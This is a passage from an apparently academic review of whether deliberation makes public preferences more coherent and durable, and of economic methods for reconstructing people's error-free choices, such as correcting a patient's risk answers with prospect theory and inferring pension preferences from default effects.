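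The Helensburgh jury started with few supporters of wind energy because several people who had told recruiters that they moderately supported it failed to turn up. The one consistent supporter reported feeling like "the only one" throughout. The jury's average score on wind power fell from 0.43 to −8.21. This is the reverse of polarisation by the formal definition, though it resembles it, because the jury began very slightly in favour. About four fifths of the shift took place on the first day, before the formal discussion. The plan for a local wind farm and the nearby nuclear submarine base, a large employer, may each have made the jurors more receptive to the case against wind power. Whatever caused the shift, recruiters could have reduced the risk by holding reserves with known opinions and calling in supporters of wind power when others dropped out.

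## Whether deliberation makes preferences more coherent

Deliberation often changes people's answers, but a decision-maker also needs to know whether the new answers fit together better than the old ones. A group's answers fit together when its members' rankings do not produce a majority cycle. For an individual, coherence means that her preferences match the reasons she gives for them and don't depend on the question's wording. If a policy will last for years, it also matters whether she would give the same answers months later. The evidence is best for groups, less direct for individuals, and mostly discouraging about how long opinions last.

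### Majority cycles

Suppose three people are choosing whether their region should generate electricity from coal, natural gas or wind. The first prefers coal to gas and gas to wind, the second prefers gas to wind and wind to coal, and the third prefers wind to coal and coal to gas. Each person's ranking is consistent. But the first and third prefer coal to gas, the first and second prefer gas to wind, and the second and third prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people would prefer a different one.

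A real group would probably vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third. Whoever sets the order would then decide the result. If the group starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, it is B. The order of the votes is therefore a frame. The political scientist William Riker argued that problems like this one undermine the idea that democratic votes have any meaning.

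Suppose the third voter changes her ranking to C, then B, then A. B now beats both A and C by two votes to one, so it wins whatever the order of voting. The three voters still have different favourites, but their rankings are now *single-peaked*, which means the options can be arranged along a line so that every voter likes the other options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Here the line is A, B, C, running from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. The third voter's old ranking did not fit this line because she liked wind best but put gas, its neighbour, last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everybody's ranking is single-peaked along the same line, there can be no cycle, and (with an odd number of voters) the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

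Discussion could bring this about without changing anybody's favourite. The third voter might learn that gas pollutes less than coal, and decide she prefers gas to coal if she can't have wind. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) calls the result meta-agreement. The voters agree on what the choice is about (how much to pay for cleaner air) but not on what to choose.

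A group of 200 people will almost never be perfectly single-peaked, so List and colleagues measure how close it comes. For each possible ordering of the options, they count the people whose rankings are single-peaked along it, then report the largest share. In the example, the line A, B, C fits two of the three original rankings and no other line does better, so the share is two thirds. The share rises to 1 after the third voter changes her mind. If nobody is indifferent between options, the share can't fall below two thirds with three options, one third with four, or two fifteenths with five. A higher share makes a cycle less likely, but only a share of 1 rules it out.

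### Thirteen issues before and after deliberation

List and colleagues calculated this share for nine deliberative polls, which covered thirteen issues in total. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue. Six of the polls were about electricity supply in Texas. The others covered Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut (the airport's future and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue). On average the share rose by 0.10, so about ten more people in every hundred had rankings that fitted a common line. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on revenue sharing.

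The improvement came from issues that had received little or moderate public attention. People already had fairly well-organised opinions on prominent issues such as the monarchy, and a weekend of discussion made no overall difference to them. The questions on prominent issues also had only three options, which leaves less room for improvement, but the pattern remains after a rough correction for this. The table shows the average change in the share, with each poll's participants split roughly in half by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end.

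| Public attention before the poll | All participants | Better informed | Less well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, New Haven revenue sharing) | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity supply) | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy) | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The last two columns leave out three Texas polls that asked too few factual questions, so their figures in the first row don't average to the overall figure. The better-informed half improved more on every issue. List and colleagues infer that learning and thinking account for at least part of the effect, since people who just copied the positions of politicians they liked would not need to learn much. On the airport and on Australia's head of state, the line that fitted the largest number of less informed participants changed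 during the event. The share of them who fitted the best line fell because many kept to the old one.

The New Haven poll also provides some evidence that the discussion itself caused the improvement. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the improvement on revenue sharing came in the period when that group discussed it, so the invitation and the reading beforehand can't explain much of it.

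Growing agreement could also explain the rise in single-peakedness, since a unanimous group is automatically single-peaked. But when List and colleagues measured how concentrated people's first choices were, they found that concentration rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In the poll for CPL, a Texas utility, 99 people initially put wind and solar power first, and no other option had more than 16 first choices. By the end, 96 people put energy conservation first, 61 new fossil fuel plants, 32 wind and solar, and 17 buying electricity from elsewhere. First choices were more divided than before, yet the share of people with single-peaked rankings had risen from 0.39 to 0.52.

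This is good evidence that deliberation can organise a group's disagreements. The practical benefit is smaller than this suggests, however, because all thirteen issues already had an option that no other could defeat in a majority vote, so deliberation was not needed to produce one. Deliberation more clearly affected which option won, since the winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

### Preferences and the reasons for them

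Single-peakedness doesn't show whether an individual's preferences are coherent, because any one person's ranking is single-peaked when the options are lined up in her own order of preference. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring individual coherence with its Deliberative Reason Index, which compares what people prefer with what they think about the issue.

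One of their cases is the jury of twelve on the Bloomfield Track, whose members changed their minds mostly during the information phase. Jurors sorted a set of statements by how much they agreed with them. Some statements were about facts, such as whether erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and others were about values, such as whether a World Heritage area should ever have any development. Jurors also ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it. For each of the 66 pairs of jurors, the researchers calculated one correlation between how the two sorted the statements and another between how they ranked the options. The index is higher when the two correlations are closer together across the pairs.

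Suppose two jurors have a correlation of 0.7 on the statements but −0.2 on the options. They hold similar views about the road but want different things done about it, which suggests that at least one of them has preferences that don't fit her reasons. If both correlations were 0.1, the jurors would agree on little, but the pair would count as perfectly consistent because they would disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about facts and values. A group can therefore score well without reaching a consensus. Most groups score between 0, which is roughly what random answers would produce, and 1.

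The Bloomfield jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, the largest improvement of any group. The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and 11 of the rises were statistically significant at the 5% level. In a model of the combined data, the average effect of taking part was 0.11. Only two control groups are available. In the Swedish city of Uppsala, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two deliberating groups on the same topic rose by 0.19 and 0.24. In a citizens' jury on genome editing, the control group's score rose by 0.02 and the jury's by 0.13. The two control groups had 39 members in total, so they give only modest support to the claim that deliberation caused the increases.

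Scores rose more in forums that spent time at the start on what Niemeyer and colleagues call group building. In the more thorough versions, participants work out their own rules for the discussion instead of having a facilitator read rules to them. The largest fall, from 0.14 to 0.02, was in a forum of 152 people that did almost no group building. Group building is inexpensive, so organisers should probably include it, but the forums also differed in many other ways. In Uppsala, where the groups discussed the same topic, the group with the most intensive preparation improved only slightly more than the group that received a simple briefing on how to deliberate.

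The index could also rise because the people who fit in least drop out. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the quality of reasoning then improved. The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who took part in the 19 forums, and if the people with missing answers were the ones who fitted in least, the scores would be too high. Organisers who report a rise in coherence should say how many people dropped out and what they thought.

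Niemeyer and colleagues say that the index measures relationships within a group, so a high score is only indirect evidence about any one member. A juror with carefully considered but unusual reasons might match nobody else and lower the score. The index also does not test whether she would rank the options the same way if the researchers described them differently. Experiments in which individuals revise their own inconsistent choices come closer to testing this, but the participants revise them alone.

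### Framing by the organisers

Organisers could create coherence by teaching everybody the same way of seeing the issue. If a briefing presents electricity supply as a choice between low prices and clean air, participants are likely to order the options from cheapest to cleanest, and their rankings will tend to become single-peaked whether or not that is the best way to compare the options. The better results among well-informed participants don't rule this out, because the people who learned the most facts from the briefing may also have adopted the most of its framing.

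The third voter in the example above might have had a good reason for preferring coal to gas. Perhaps her region mines its own coal and would have to import gas from a hostile neighbour. If the briefing never mentions security of supply, she may come to feel that her objection to gas doesn't matter and rank gas above coal. The group would then have no cycle and a clear winner, but its ranking would no longer reflect a relevant consideration.

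Niemeyer and colleagues reply that a single frame is unlikely to prevail when advocates from several sides address the participants, and that their own analysis found no sign that experts' framing drove the changes. They add that there would be nothing wrong with participants accepting an expert's framework after reflecting on it. That seems right if participants have seen an alternative. But researchers also choose the statements that go into the index, usually 20 to 40 taken from public debate, and a consideration missing from both the briefing and the list could disappear without affecting the score. A direct test would be to brief some tables on price and pollution and others on security of supply. If the same line emerged in both groups, the organisers could reasonably say they had not imposed it.

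### Conformity and attachment to the group

Participants may also conform to one another. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that this would usually lower their index, because people would agree on the options but not on the reasons. Conforming on both would raise the index, but pairs who still disagreed on both also became more consistent. The researchers also point out that participants answered in private, so they had nothing to gain socially by conforming.

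The point about privacy is the weakest part of this reply. In the Colorado experiment, people's anonymous opinions became more extreme after discussion, and a laboratory study shows that a group can influence private choices even when real money is at stake. Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, placed 240 people, mostly students, in groups of five and randomly gave each member a position from rich to poor. Everybody then ranked seven ways of dividing money among the five members. The most unequal division gave them €26.50, €16, €11, €5 and €1.50. The most equal gave each member €11 but reduced the total from €60 to €55. The middle member received €11 in every case and so had no financial interest in the outcome.

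In most of the groups, members discussed the options for ten minutes in a written chat and then ranked them again in private. The share who put the equal division first rose from 46% to 65%, and the share who put the most unequal division first fell from 40% to 20%. The experimenters then moved everybody into new groups, with the same positions but no discussion, and asked them to rank the options again. Support for the equal division fell to 55%.

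The reversal came mainly from the rich members. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most egalitarian ranking, their average rose from 0.08 to 0.39 after the chat, then fell to 0.16 in the new groups. The middle members' average rose from 0.69 to 0.87 and was still 0.85 in the new groups. People who learned how their group had chosen and then wrote down arguments alone, instead of chatting, shifted about a quarter as much overall as those who chatted.

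Ferreira and colleagues attribute the part of the shift that disappeared in the new groups to social identity, meaning the attachment people form to those they have talked with. They estimate that this explains about half of the overall shift and about three quarters of the shift among the rich. The rest would come from persuasion and from people comparing themselves with others, though the experiment can't reliably separate the two. These proportions assume that someone persuaded in one group stays persuaded in the next, but a rich member might need to hear the case for equality again. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence of conformity in the narrow sense of moving towards the majority view, since groups moved towards equality regardless of what most of their members had initially wanted. A researcher who checks only for that kind of conformity will therefore miss the influence of social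 identity.

Whether the rich members' reversal is incoherent depends on what counts as the same option. The sums were identical, but the first time the rich were giving up money for people they had just talked to, and the second time for strangers. Many people think it reasonable to be more generous to those they know. The reversal is still a problem for a decision-maker, because a tax or a benefit mostly affects people the participants have never met. The middle members' opinion is probably the better guide in this case, since they had no money at stake and their opinion stayed the same when they moved to a new group.

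### How long the changes last

America in One Room, the deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, is the best source on this because its organisers questioned participants and a control group again the following year. Participants considered 47 proposals, 26 of which had sharply divided Republicans from Democrats beforehand. On 20 of those 26, the two parties' average positions moved closer together over the weekend, while the control group's opinions hardly changed.

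Ten months later, much of this movement had disappeared. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers to the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.34 before the event to 3.17 just after it, but was back at 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. The exception was health care, where the small shift from 4.03 to 3.79 mostly remained. But comparison with the control group's changes over the same ten months suggests that the event had almost no lasting effect on policy opinions.

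The weekend itself may have produced the opinions participants expressed there. Or participants may have worked out what they thought, before an unusually bitter election campaign and their usual friends and news sources drew them back to their old opinions. The follow-up doesn't show which explanation is right. Returning to an old opinion doesn't show that it was the true one, because the same surroundings may have produced it originally.

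Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion does not matter much for public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. This is persuasive for a one-time decision, such as whether to build a bridge, but less so for a policy that depends on continuing public support, such as a carbon tax that rises every year. Officials can say that citizens supported the tax after studying it, but they should not assume that the same citizens will keep supporting it.

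The difference in voting intentions lasted longer. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Some of this gap probably existed from the start, because before the event participants were on average about a third of a point more liberal than the control group and included slightly more Democrats and fewer Republicans. When Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, taking such differences into account, participants with moderately liberal to middling opinions still favoured Biden more than predicted. They attribute this to the weekend making people more engaged in politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely, and more of them thought their opinions were worth listening to. Greater engagement would be a benefit, but it gives an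 agency no reason to expect that the policy preferences it recorded will last.

### Did the participants already have these preferences?

If people's preferences are more coherent after deliberation, they may have had orderly preferences all along that the discussion helped them express, or they may have formed them during the event. List and colleagues think both happen. On an issue such as revenue sharing, where the options have a natural order from no sharing to compulsory sharing, deliberation helps people see that order. On other issues, it seems to help them create one.

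If participants are discovering something they already had, separate groups from the same population should reach similar conclusions. The Texas polls show some sign of this. In three of the six, the majority's preferred policy changed from renewable power to conservation, and in the other three it stayed the same. But the polls used the same format and nearly the same options, so a shared slant would have had a similar effect. Talking in a group can also produce agreement between groups, as it did in the experiment with rich and poor members. For the comparison to be informative, different organisers would need to prepare the briefings independently. If their groups then reached opposite conclusions, it would be hard to argue that the population had a single latent preference.

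Looking at values and preferences separately is more promising. Before the Bloomfield jury met, its members already agreed to a fair extent about the considerations, but not about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame campaigners on both sides, whose misleading claims had divided people who had a good deal in common. By the end, jurors agreed about the options about as much as they did about the considerations. This suggests that they constructed new preferences from values they already held, in which case "revealing" and "constructing" each describe part of what happened. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that individual jurors' answers to the value statements stayed roughly the same while their rankings of the options changed. It would also be worth checking in larger groups, since this jury had twelve members and was the most dramatic of the 19 cases.

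Organisers can also change the frame after the event by rewording the question, switching the default or moving people to a new group. A preference that disappears under these changes is unlikely to have existed before the event. If it survives, it is more likely to have existed, but this isn't proof, because people can also keep preferences that arose by accident, as they did in the headphone experiment.

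Asking participants which of their answers they endorse would help a decision-maker who has to choose between those answers. In a follow-up survey, organisers could show each person what she said before the event, just after it and a year later, and ask which answer she stands by and why. This would be a fairer way to choose than assuming that either the first or the most recent answer is authentic. It would not establish when she formed the preference, since people can wholeheartedly endorse an opinion they formed recently.

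Even with all these tests, there is a limit to what we can establish about a person's views after hearing all the arguments. Cailloux (2023), in *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, makes this precise. He calls an argument decisive for a person if she chooses the option it supports whenever it is the last or second-last argument she has heard, whatever came before, so no single reply is enough to change her mind back. She has a deliberated preference for an option if at least one argument for it is decisive, and no deliberated preference if no option has such an argument.

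Cailloux's example is a teacher deciding whether to adopt a new teaching method. Suppose she would accept it after hearing argument 1 and then argument 2, but reject it after hearing them in the reverse order. Then neither argument is decisive, and she may have no deliberated preference. Nobody can observe both reactions, because she can't unhear the arguments after hearing them in one order. Cailloux proves that, when there are at least two arguments, we can never verify by observation a theory that lets us infer something about a person's deliberated preference from her reactions.

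Such a theory might still be falsifiable, which for Cailloux means that if it is false, some possible observation would show this. The claim that every teacher will accept the method after hearing argument 1 is falsifiable, because a single refusal refutes it. The claim that a particular teacher would accept it either after hearing only argument 1 or after hearing only argument 2 is not falsifiable, because once the teacher has heard one argument, we can no longer test the other alone. Cailloux leaves open whether in some cases no true theory is both falsifiable and informative about individuals' deliberated preferences.

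Organisers can partly get around the problem by giving different people the same arguments in different orders. Suppose an agency wants to claim that residents would support a reservoir if they considered it properly. It could randomly assign half of the discussion tables to hear from the farmers first and the other half to hear from the engineers first. If the two halves reached clearly different conclusions, the order of the speakers would have affected the result, and the agency should not present it as what residents really wanted. If they reached similar conclusions, the agency would have better evidence for its claim, though an argument that nobody raised might still change residents' minds.

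## How to reconstruct the choices people would make without error

The people affected by a decision are not always available to deliberate about it. A doctor with an unconscious patient has to act on whatever the patient said earlier, and an employer choosing the default for a pension plan may have only enrolment records. In such cases, an analyst can use idealised reconstruction. Economists use a form called *preference purification*, which removes supposed errors from choices people have already made. It has four main versions, which need different data and rest on different assumptions.

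| Procedure | What the analyst needs | What it produces | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard suspect choices | One person's choices in several settings | A partial ranking of the options | The analyst has discarded the right choices |
| Model the error and subtract it | A person's choices and a theory of how they go wrong | A corrected value for each option | The theory is accurate, and what it removes is error |
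| Use people the frame does not move | The choices of two similar groups under different frames | The share of unmoved people who prefer each option | The frame pulls everyone the same way, and unmoved people choose what they prefer |
| Use informed stand-ins | The choices of well-informed people | A prediction of what others would choose if informed | The two groups differ only in what they know |

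### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin by separating the *objects* a person chooses between from the *ancillary conditions* under which she chooses. Ancillary conditions are features of the setting that may affect her choice but that somebody choosing on her behalf should ignore, such as the order of a list. A *generalised choice situation* is a set of objects together with the ancillary conditions. In the mug experiment, the objects are a mug and a sum of money, and whether the person is asked to sell or to choose is an ancillary condition.

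Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding whether something belongs to the object or to the setting by asking whether it would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the object. The time of the choice belongs to the setting. The test doesn't settle every case. A seller might say that losing a mug feels different from never having had one. If the analyst accepts this, the sellers and choosers faced different objects, and there is no inconsistency to remove.

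The analyst then ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose one student gave both of the median valuations from the mug experiment, $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. The mug ranks above $3, because she would take the mug in either role, and $8 ranks above the mug. She would keep the mug over $5 as a seller but take the $5 as a chooser, so the rule doesn't rank the mug against $5. If a university lost her mug, the rule would show that $3 was too little compensation and $8 was enough, but not whether an amount between $3.12 and $7.12 was enough.

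Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking can do better without overruling a choice the analyst has agreed to respect. They also prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, even when choices between pairs do. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked relative to each other, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

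The only way to fill the gaps is to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because she overlooked one or wrongly predicted its consequences. They imagine a man who picks one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we will rely on the choice he made when he heard both descriptions. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before crossing the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Here the analyst would rely on what the same pedestrians do when they are paying attention. On this account, a *mistake* is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

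These cases are easy because nobody wants to be hit by a car. A harder one comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For a given delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. An analyst who thinks that hunger impairs people's judgement would discard the afternoon choices. Another might think that people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like, and discard the choices made after lunch. Either decision would remove the conflict, but the choices themselves don't show which is right.

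The analyst could ask the workers which choice they stand by, as organisers can ask participants after a deliberation. Bernheim and Rangel object that the answer would be just another choice made in a particular setting, and that giving it special status would be arbitrary. They are right that asking isn't neutral, since workers might answer differently before and after lunch, but it leaves the decision to the workers.

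Going by the most frequent choice would not be neutral either, because the result would depend on how the analyst counted. People may also see their options most clearly in a rare setting. For disputed cases, Bernheim and Rangel advise the analyst to label a setting as provisionally suspect, leave out the choices made in it, and check whether the ranking changes when she puts them back. The dispute matters only if the ranking changes, and readers can then see exactly which judgement it depends on.

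### Modelling the error and subtracting it

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, similarly describe a choice as a set of alternatives, A, together with a frame, f. According to Infante and colleagues, Salant and Rubinstein also assume that the person has underlying preferences that do not depend on the frame, an assumption Bernheim and Rangel avoid. On this account, the frame triggers a rule of thumb, and the rule and the preferences together produce the choice. An analyst who knows the rule can work backwards to the preferences.

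Suppose a diner reads a menu from the top and orders the first dish that he considers good enough. If he orders the third dish, we can infer that the first two were not good enough, but not that he likes the third more than the fourth. If he had read the whole menu and ordered the same dish, we could infer that he liked it best. What we can infer from his order therefore depends on which rule he followed. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, warn that conclusions about welfare often depend on a choice between models that are hard to distinguish using behaviour alone.

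Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, apply this approach to medical decisions. As Infante and colleagues present the problem, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical health risks. Because the doctor can't discuss the inconsistencies with him, Bleichrodt and colleagues propose correcting his answers numerically. They treat expected utility theory as describing how people should choose under risk, and prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky developed, as describing how they actually choose.

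Suppose the patient said that he would be indifferent between living with a chronic condition for certain and taking a gamble with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. Set the value of full health at 1 and the value of death at 0, and call the value of the chronic condition u. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so:

u = (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.85

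Prospect theory interprets the same answer differently. The patient takes the chronic condition as his starting point, because he can have it for certain. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, and death is a loss of u. Losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor called λ (lambda). The patient also misweights probabilities. He treats a probability p of a gain as if it were w⁺(p), and a probability 1 − p of a loss as if it were w⁻(1 − p). If he is indifferent, the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

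w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Moving all the terms that contain u to one side and dividing gives:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. Their formula for the weights is w(p) = pᶜ / [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For the 85% chance of a gain, 0.85 to the power 0.61 is 0.906 and 0.15 to the power 0.61 is 0.314. These add up to 1.220, which becomes 1.385 when raised to the power 1/0.61. The weight is therefore 0.906 / 1.385, or 0.654. The same steps with c = 0.69 give the 15% chance of a loss a weight of 0.270 / 1.246, or 0.217. So:

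u = 0.654 / [0.654 + (2.25 × 0.217)] = 0.654 / 1.142 = 0.57

The correction lowers the value of the chronic condition because it attributes much of the patient's reluctance to gamble to loss aversion and misweighted probabilities. This could reverse a treatment decision. Suppose an operation offers a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. The doctor should not operate if she uses the uncorrected value of 0.85, which is above 0.70, but she should if she uses the corrected value, which is below it. She would then expose the patient to a 30% risk of death, although he had said he would accept no more than 15%.

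Bleichrodt and colleagues have some evidence for their correction. In one standard method of measuring the value of a health state, people state what probability of success would make a gamble as good as a certain outcome. In another, they state what certain outcome would be as good as a given gamble. The two methods should give the same values but often don't, and in an experiment the correction removed the discrepancies. This suggests that prospect theory describes the patterns in people's answers well, but it doesn't show that the patterns are errors. After careful thought, a patient who dreads losing the life he has might want his doctor to give that dread full weight.

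A doctor could also correct only the misweighted probabilities, if she regards them as an error but sees loss aversion as part of what the patient cares about. She would keep λ at 2.25 and use the true probabilities. The patient would then accept an operation only if p × 0.43 were greater than 2.25 × (1 − p) × 0.57, which requires at least a 75% chance of success. The minimum is therefore 85%, 75% or 57%, depending on what the doctor counts as error, and an operation with a 70% chance of success meets only the last of these. The parameters are also uncertain, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from other people's choices about money. Infante and colleagues describe the proposal as fitting prospect theory to the patient's own answers, which would be better if he had given enough of them.

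Correcting false beliefs is less contentious. Infante and colleagues describe work by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer from a person's bets how likely he thinks various events are. If his beliefs don't match the actual frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin work out what he would have chosen with accurate beliefs. If a patient refuses an operation because he thinks it kills one patient in three, when it kills one in fifty, his doctor can call that belief an error without taking a position on how much he should fear death.

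### Learning from people the frame does not move

Employers usually see each worker make an enrolment decision only once, under one default, so they can't compare it with the same person's choice under another default. Goldin and Reck show what employers can learn by comparing groups. For example, 40% of workers might enrol in a pension plan when they have to opt in, while 90% of a similar group enrol when they have to opt out.

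Goldin and Reck assume that a default only pulls people towards it, so nobody would enrol when they had to opt in but leave the plan when enrolment was automatic. The 40% who opted in would therefore have stayed in the plan if enrolment had been the default. The 10% who opted out would have stayed out if they had needed to opt in. These two groups choose consistently and make up 50% of the workforce. Among them, 40 out of 50, or 80%, prefer to enrol.

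The other half of the workforce takes whichever option is the default, so the employer can't infer their preferences from their choices. The share of all workers who want to enrol could be anywhere from 40%, if none of this half want to, to 90%, if all of them do. The employer can't narrow that range without a further assumption.

If some workers are contrarians who enrol only when enrolment isn't the default, the range is even wider. For example, 10% of workers could be contrarians, 30% could enrol under either default and 60% could follow the default. This would also produce enrolment rates of 40% and 90%. All the consistent choosers would want to enrol, but anywhere from 30% to 100% of all workers could want to.

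The method also assumes that the two groups are alike and that workers' preferences don't depend on the default. The second assumption could fail if workers take the default as their employer's advice about which option is better. A third assumption, that consistent choosers choose what they prefer, is harder to check. For example, a worker might stay out of the plan under both defaults because she always puts off saving until next year. The method would count her as preferring not to enrol, because it removes only errors caused by the default. An analyst who thinks procrastination is also an error would have to correct for it another way.

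To learn more about the people who follow the default, an employer could make the default easier to resist. Suppose it gives a random half of new workers a much simpler form for changing their enrolment. Among them, 55% enrol when they have to opt in and 75% when they have to opt out. Now 80% of workers choose consistently (55% who enrol and 25% who don't), compared with 50% before. The simpler form added 30 percentage points of consistent choosers, of which 15 points are people who want to enrol. So only half of the people who needed the simpler form prefer enrolment, compared with 80% of those who ignored the default from the start. The range for the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment also narrows, to between 55% and 75%. Goldin and Reck call a change like this a decision quality instrument. It works only if it affects how easily people can act on their preferences without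 changing those preferences.

### Using informed people as stand-ins

An analyst can also use well-informed people's choices to predict what others would choose if they knew as much. Bernheim and Rangel likewise suggest that, for people whose own choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, the analyst look at what similar people with sound judgement choose. Goldin and Reck mention other research that identifies experts by their occupation, experience or familiarity with the subject. For example, to learn which painkillers people would buy if they understood the ingredients, an analyst could look at what pharmacists buy for themselves.

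This assumes that pharmacists differ from other customers only in what they know. They may also be richer or less anxious about side effects. The analyst can compare them with customers of similar age and income, but can't match people on characteristics she hasn't measured.

Random assignment avoids this problem. An experimenter gives some shoppers the relevant facts and uses their choices as a guide to what the rest would choose with the same facts. The economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky applied this kind of reasoning to light bulbs in 2015. In an invented example, 30% of shoppers buy an efficient bulb when they see only its price, and 45% do when they also see each bulb's running cost. The analyst would conclude that the missing information lowers the share who buy the efficient bulb by 15 percentage points. The 55% of informed shoppers who still choose the other bulb may dislike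 the efficient bulb's light or expect to move house soon, so the analyst has no reason to call them mistaken.

The experimenter also has to decide which facts an informed shopper should have. An experimenter who uses a label showing running costs treats ignorance of those costs as the error. Adding carbon emissions to the label might lead to different choices, and some shoppers would see it as campaigning. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want with full information face a more extreme version of this problem.

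Goldin and Reck's study of a real pension plan uses consistent choosers as the stand-ins, so the analyst doesn't have to identify experts in advance. The data come from a large American health care and insurance company that stopped asking new employees to opt in in April 1998 and began enrolling them automatically, with a contribution of 3% of salary. The company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. Enrolment was 49.1% among employees who had to opt in and 85.9% among those who could opt out. Employees hired before and after the change had similar observable characteristics.

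If the default only pulls people towards it, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. To estimate what the whole workforce wanted, Goldin and Reck had to make further assumptions about the employees who followed the default.

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may do the opposite of the default | 35.0% to 100% |
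| The default only pulls people towards it | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| In addition, consistent choosers are at least as keen to enrol as default followers | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Default followers want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, people depart from the default only if they care enough about the decision | 69.2% |

The third row has some support in the data, because groups of employees with more consistent choosers also tended to have a larger share of those choosers who preferred to enrol. The fourth row uses consistent choosers as stand-ins for colleagues with the same characteristics, which implies that 70.9% of default followers wanted to enrol. In the last row, default followers are closer to indifferent, so their preferences divide more evenly and only 56.1% want to enrol.

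Both models imply that most employees wanted to enrol, but their estimates for the default followers differ by about 15 percentage points, and enrolment records alone can't show which is right. The second model seems more plausible for pensions, because people with a lot to gain from leaving the default have a reason to fill in the form. A trial of simpler forms would provide better evidence.

The study also shows why an analyst should be careful about treating a failure to enrol as an error. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the company's contributions, and those likely to leave sooner disproportionately preferred not to enrol. An analyst who assumed that everyone should save for retirement might have discarded their choices, even though they may have understood the plan.

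### Detecting choices that need correction

All four procedures would be easier to defend if analysts had a reliable test for error. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three possible tests in *When Are Decisions Improvable*. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, knew exactly what she wanted and could always find the best option would choose differently. They prefer this term to "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb may be sensible for a busy person even if someone with more time could choose better for her.

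Analysts can test whether a choice is an error in three ways. They can check whether people understand the facts of the decision. They can ask people how confident they are in their choice, and treat low confidence as a sign of error. They can also use pattern matching, which means giving people a similar task that has a correct answer, such as one that looks like a gamble but pays a fixed sum that people can calculate. If people show the same pattern in both tasks, and it is clearly wrong in the second, the analyst infers that it is probably an error in the first as well.

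Bernheim and colleagues tried these tests in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They focused on two patterns. Many people turn down favourable gambles even when the stakes are small. Many also prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch to the larger prize when the experimenter reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect.

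The tests gave conflicting results. Checking people's understanding identified neither pattern as an error, while pattern matching identified both. The confidence test implied that people who did *not* show the patterns were the ones making errors. An analyst could therefore have used one test to discard the cautious choices and another to discard the bold ones.

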